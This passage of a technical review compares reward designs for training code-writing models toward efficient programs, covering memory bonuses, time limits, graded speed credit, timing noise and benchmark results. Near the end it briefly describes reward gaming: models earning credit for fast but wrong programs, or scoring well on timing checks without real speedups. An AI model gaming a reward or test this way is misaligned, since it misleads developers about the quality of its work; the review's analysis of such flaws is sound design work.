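This example also shows two weaknesses of the formula. First, the bonus depends on the unit of measurement. The second program gets 0.14 if memory is measured in megabytes, but 0.998 if it is measured in gigabytes, because the difference becomes about 0.002. Second, the program that uses the least memory in a group always gets the full bonus, however wasteful it is. If only one program is correct, it gets the full bonus even if it stores a table a thousand times larger than it needs.

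The planner's reward combines the accuracy of the resulting programs with an estimate of their time complexity. A plan that leads to a fast but wrong program still gets credit for speed, because that credit doesn't depend on correctness.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the trained pair solved 73.9% of MBPP problems on the first attempt, up from 67.7%, so the missing gate didn't prevent gains in correctness. Average memory use fell by 5% on MBPP and 4% on Codeforces problems but rose by 1% on CodeContests. Average running time fell on all four benchmarks that Dou and colleagues used. They didn't train a version without the memory bonus, so the changes can't be attributed to it, and better planning alone could reduce memory use.

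### Comparing the designs

| Work | What counts as efficient | How the reward protects correctness | How it handles noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambon and colleagues | Rank among human solutions on large inputs | Only correct and fast programs earn 1 | Isolated machines, drift correction and a pass-or-fail reward |
| Jing and colleagues | Share of the gap to an expert's time | Any correct program earns more than any wrong one | One timing per program in training, median of three in evaluation |
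| Du and colleagues | Improvement on an earlier program | Speed counts only if all tests pass | Separate containers with one processor core each |
| Dou and colleagues | Memory close to the leanest correct program in the group | Memory counts only if all tests pass | No special treatment |

The rewards that need the least data also give the weakest measure of efficiency. DMC-Optim has about 135 verified human solutions per timed problem, enough to show what a good running time is. Afterburner needs only the program it is improving, but cutting a running time from 80 seconds to 40 gets the same reward as cutting it from 2 seconds to 1, even if a good program takes a hundredth of a second. None of these comparisons checks whether a program is fast enough for its purpose. The fixed half-second limit in the Meta experiments is most like a contest's rule, and it worked nearly as well as ranking.

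The teams disagree about timing noise. Du and colleagues argue that a little of it can help the model keep learning, because it prevents the rewards in a group from becoming identical. But if 16 programs are equally fast, noise makes their rewards differ at random, and the model learns to favour programs that are no better than the others. Du and colleagues report no experiment comparing training with and without noise. Chambon and colleagues found that pass-or-fail thresholds and larger batches, which both reduce the influence of noise, gave better results.

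In RLPF, timing noise affects the reward more when the baseline and the expert's program take similar times. In the example with 10 and 2 seconds, a 10% error in timing the 4-second program changes its reward by 0.05. If the baseline takes 1.1 seconds and the expert's program takes 1, a 10% error in timing a program halfway between them is larger than the whole gap, so a single timing could make that program look slower than the baseline or faster than the expert's.

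## The case for and against performance checks in the reward

Rewarding speed in training can make programs faster. Whether a developer should do it depends on the drawbacks of the check and on what else could achieve the same result. The developer can test only for correctness, add tests with large inputs and a time limit so generous that only programs whose running time grows too fast with input size fail, or give graded credit for measured speed.

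### What each design gives a slow program

Suppose a task allows lists of up to 100,000 items and the reference solution is O(n log n). At ten million steps a second, the reference takes about 0.17 seconds on the longest list, and a program that takes n² steps needs 1,000 seconds. The time limit is ten times the reference's time, or 1.7 seconds. Under graded credit, a correct program earns the reference's time divided by its own, up to 1, and a wrong program earns nothing.

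| Program | Correctness tests only | Large inputs, generous limit | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as fast as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, same growth rate, three times slower | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Correct, quadratic | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Wrong, however fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correctness tests alone take little compute, give nearly the same results on every run, and add no requirements beyond those in the problem. They also concentrate training on wrong answers, which can hurt a model's results far more than slow code does, as they did for Qwen3-32B on EffiBench-X.

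If the reward checks only correctness, a correct brute-force program gets the same reward as a correct efficient one, and brute force is often easier to get right. Suppose a model uses brute force in half its attempts and gets it right 90% of the time, and uses an efficient algorithm in the other half and gets it right 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so training would make brute force, which averages 0.9, more common. If the tests include an input too large for brute force to finish, its attempts get 0 while the efficient ones still average 0.7, so training would make the efficient algorithm more common instead.

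Something like this may have happened when Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B for correctness alone, since a growing share of its correct programs were slower than typical human solutions.

The most direct remedy is to test programs on large inputs with a generous time limit. In the example, the quadratic program takes about 6,000 times as many steps as the reference, so it would need a constant factor 600 times smaller to finish in time. A program with the right growth rate can take almost ten times as long as the reference and still pass. The model can therefore write plain code, and ordinary timing errors rarely change the result. In the Meta experiments, even a fixed half-second limit worked nearly as well as ranking programs against human solutions.

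This check can't distinguish between similar growth rates. At 100,000 items, an O(n log n) program takes only about 17 times as many steps as an O(n) one, and a difference in constant factors can easily hide that. The check also gives a slow correct program the same reward as a wrong one, so a model that rarely finds the efficient algorithm has little to learn from.

Once every attempt uses the right algorithm, a generous time limit gives them all the same reward, while graded credit still favours the faster ones. This difference matters in software where a 30% saving is valuable. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) gave AI agents eight hours per task to speed up the code used to train and run AI models. GPT-6 Astra achieved a validated speedup on 16 of 20 tasks, with a median of 1.33 times the original speed. A limit of ten times the reference's time would give no credit for these speedups.

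Graded credit for speed needs good reference times and precise measurement. It worked in RLPF, which had an expert's reference time for every task, but in the Meta experiments a sliding scale did worse than a pass-or-fail threshold. It can also train models to make small savings, such as faster input and output.

### Correct but slow patches in real repositories

People who argue for speed rewards often cite evidence from whole codebases. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 498 changes that human experts made to speed up nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. An agent receives the library as it was before the change and a slow script that uses it, and has to make the script run faster without breaking the library's existing tests.

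Chambon and colleagues cite this benchmark at the start of their paper because Claude 4.5 Sonnet's patches were correct 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the expert speedup. The 4.1% is easy to misread because it is a harmonic mean over all tasks, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, and a patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup (a factor of 1). If an agent matched the expert on nine tasks and failed a tenth that the expert had made 100 times as fast, its overall score would be 10 / (9 + 100), or 0.09.

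The typical patch therefore did much better than 4.1%. The current version of the paper also gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a higher score, 11.6%, and the best model 22.5%. The outcomes of individual patches give a clearer picture:

| Model | Failed the tests | Correct, slower than the original | Correct, faster than the original but not the expert | Correct, faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
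| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |

About 60% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct patches fell short of the expert's, compared with about 42% of GPT-5.2's.

In these tasks, agents are told to make code faster, so the results show little about how models write code when nobody mentions speed. Agents that fall short have usually missed the improvement. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions the agents never edited. The agents also tended to stop after their first measurable speedup, with more than half of their 100 allowed actions unused. Training that gives no credit for further speed could encourage them to stop early, but Ma and colleagues didn't test the cause.

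Newer agents do better on such tasks. When *GSO*, another benchmark of repository optimisation, came out in 2025, the best model solved fewer than 5% of its tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports GSO scores of 0.37 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, though the two sources may score it differently. The same models scored 0.70 to 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists mostly of bug fixes, and 0.23 to 0.27 on AlgoTune, which asks for faster numerical programs.

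Prashank Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation in *Beyond Passing Tests* covered thirteen current models, on tasks that ask for speed and tasks that don't. Models that solved more tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of general repository work, also did better on GSO and SWE-fficiency, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. But on short functions, the share of contest problems a model solved had a correlation of only 0.22 with its EvalPerf score and 0.15 with its Beyond score on Mercury.

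Stronger models are thus better at making code faster on request, but when they aren't asked for speed, the functions they write are no faster than those of weaker models. This would be expected if training had rewarded correctness and not speed. It could also be that these older benchmarks, with their many short, familiar problems, leave little room for a better model to write faster code.

### Slow worst cases in well-tested software

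Human-written code has the same weakness, and ordinary testing can miss it for years. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for it in five mature projects: the standard Python implementation, the Java Development Kit, the Zig and Rust compilers, and vLLM, which runs language models. The tool looks for functions with loops and library calls that could hide slow operations. A language model then writes a generator for inputs of any chosen size. The tool times each function on increasingly large inputs and flags it if the running time grows clearly faster than n log n, where n is the input size.

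The search found 162 previously unknown slow worst cases. Maintainers have confirmed 84 of them and fixed 41. Copying was the most common cause. A loop that repeatedly removes the first character of a string makes Python copy the rest each time, much as AlphaCode's backspace program kept moving a whole list.

One exponential-time function in Python's standard library dates from 2013. It works out the order of a class's ancestors and recomputes the same results for overlapping branches, much as the simplest recursive Fibonacci program does. Storing the results removes the problem.

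These cases support testing on large inputs, because years of correctness tests and expert review hadn't exposed them. But one exponential-time function went unreported in Python for 13 years, so few users can have run into it. Slow worst cases matter most when strangers control the input, since an attacker could use one to tie up a server.

### Requirements that the problem didn't state

A hidden speed check can fail a program that does everything the problem asked. For example, a triple loop is a correct answer to HumanEval's problem about three numbers that sum to zero, which doesn't specify the length of the list. A reward that fails this program trains the model to guess the grader's unstated requirements.

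Stating the limits in the prompt, as contest problems do, makes the check fair. For example, the prompt could say that the list has up to 10,000 numbers and the program must finish within 10 seconds. But a model might then learn to write efficient code only when the prompt mentions limits, which ordinary users rarely do. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a similar weakness in several quality benchmarks, which measure how well a model follows instructions because their prompts ask for the quality being tested. To avoid this, the prompt could describe the use in ordinary words, such as "a day's log of several million lines", and leave the model to work out how fast the program must be.

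A related objection is that simple code is often better. Many programs never receive a large input, and a short program is easier to read and check. Optimisation can also make code worse in other ways. Ma and colleagues found that agents often relied on module-wide caches, or on changes to library functions that could affect unrelated code, while the experts kept their changes local. Few studies of faster code check for such problems. Among the methods that improve a program using speed measurements, Kadam found one that reported its effect on code complexity, which ranged from a 1% decrease to a 21% increase.

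A generous time limit on inputs of the stated size largely answers this objection, because it fails simple code only when that code is too slow. For lists of up to 100 numbers, the triple loop passes easily. But credit graded by speed would give the set program a much higher reward, although no user would notice the difference.

### Slow languages, busy machines and computing costs

With a fixed time limit, an algorithm that passes in C++ can fail in Python, and a program that runs close to the limit can fail because the machine is busy. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites measurements by Yang and colleagues in which running times varied by about 12% and instruction counts by 0.03%. The errors can be much larger on small tests. Chambon and colleagues mention a case in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times as fast.

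Setting the limit as a multiple of a reference run solves most of these timing problems, provided the reference is in the same language and runs on the same machine at about the same time. If the machine slows down, the limit rises with it. With a limit of ten times the reference's time, a program that takes five times as long as the reference still passes even if its measured time is too high by a factor of 1.91. Isolating the runs also helps, and Ma and colleagues gave each timing process its own processor cores and a fixed share of memory. The remaining drawback is the need for a reference solution in every language the model uses, although a model can translate an existing one, as was done for EffiBench-X.

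Large inputs also take longer to run. On DMC-Optim's training problems, the 95th-percentile run time was about 1.3 seconds on the new tests, roughly nine times that on the original tests. Suppose a training step produces 2,000 programs and runs each on five large inputs, with a 2-second limit per input. In the worst case, that takes 20,000 seconds of processor time, or about 78 seconds on 256 cores. Running the small correctness tests first saves much of this time, because programs that fail them never reach the large inputs. If testing stops at the first timeout, a slow program uses up only one time limit.

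Speed checks also need large inputs, and models don't always write them well. Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash speed improvements made by experts and had it write test scripts for them. In 47% of cases, the script showed no significant speedup. Purpose-built generators such as WEDGE and STGEN do more to ensure that their inputs are valid and demanding, but they add model calls and running time.

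### Fast but wrong programs

A reward for speed can favour programs that are fast because they skip part of the work. The standard solution is a correctness gate, which kept the share of correct programs almost unchanged in the Meta experiments.

The gate can reward wrong programs if the correctness tests are weak. With HumanEval's tests alone, the fast but faulty Fermat test for prime numbers and the slow but correct trial division both earn 1. If a developer adds a large prime and a time limit, the Fermat program still earns 1 but trial division earns 0, so the wrong program now gets a higher reward than the right one. If the developer also adds 341, which the Fermat test wrongly calls prime, only the program that stops at the square root earns 1. A developer who adds a speed check therefore needs better correctness tests, and should check the outputs on the large inputs as well as the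 running time.

Rewarding any measured score can also produce programs that score well without being faster in real use, so a developer should vary the timing inputs and hide them from the model.

### Prompting for speed

A developer could leave the reward unchanged and ask for fast code in the prompt. This takes almost no effort, but in EvalPerf's experiments it didn't reliably make programs faster and often made them less correct.

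The October 2026 re-evaluation tested the idea on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. With a single attempt per problem, all four models scored lower on EvalPerf, by 0.2 to 5.7 points, when given an instruction naming the desired quality. Some of these drops are too small to distinguish from chance.

Kadam also let each method use four calls to the model and compared it with best-of-n, a simple baseline that generates several programs, drops those that fail the example tests in the prompt, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from automatic code checkers. Across six methods and four models, the methods beat the baseline in 22 of 24 comparisons on Mercury's timing score but in only 5 on EvalPerf's score, which is based on instruction counts.

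A larger comparison on Gemma 4 31B covered 66 published methods, of which 22 aim at speed. All 22 produced faster programs on EffiBench than a single ordinary attempt, but only 9 improved the EvalPerf score. Timing noise probably doesn't explain the EffiBench gains, because only 2 of the 44 methods with other aims produced faster programs there. The speed methods may have made small savings that count on EffiBench's inputs but matter little on EvalPerf's much larger ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues saw a similar split when they added examples of fast code to Copilot's prompts.

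None of the 22 speed methods beat best-of-n on EvalPerf by more than the margin of error, even though that baseline never measures speed. Choosing programs by speed should strengthen the baseline, as it did on ENAMEL when Hajizadeh and Jana kept the fastest of three programs.

### Fine-tuning on efficient code

Fine-tuning on examples of efficient code is another alternative. It needs no timing during training, and the finished model can write a program in one call. But in Afterburner's experiments, the fine-tuned version ended up doing much worse than the version trained with a reward.

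Kadam fine-tuned the two Gemma models in three ways, all of which favoured correct programs with few warnings from code checkers. This reduced the number of warnings but didn't change the EvalPerf score by more than the margin of error in any of the six cases. A developer who wants faster code therefore has to choose the training examples for speed, which means timing them on large inputs. Fine-tuning then needs most of the same tests as a speed reward.

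### Optimising afterwards

The last alternative is to accept whatever correct program the model writes and improve it later. Feedback from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, can help, but the result can depend on how detailed the feedback is. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a test of Effi-Learner with the 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Giving the model line-by-line measurements cut the running time of its programs by 9.6%, while giving it only the total time and memory increased the running time by 51.9%.

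This approach keeps training simple and puts effort only into code that needs it, but it uses more compute each time. In Kadam's comparison, methods that use tool feedback made a median of about five model calls per task, while a fine-tuned model made one. A model that has learned to choose the right algorithm avoids those extra calls on every program it writes.

Somebody also has to notice that the program is slow. SWE-fficiency gives the agent a slow script to start from, but a user who tries a slow new function on six numbers sees nothing wrong. Automatic searches can catch some of these cases. Using a cheap model, Xie and colleagues spent about $0.006 per function on model fees. On 281 functions from Python's email module, their tool found 71% of those with a slow worst case, and about a third of its warnings were false alarms.
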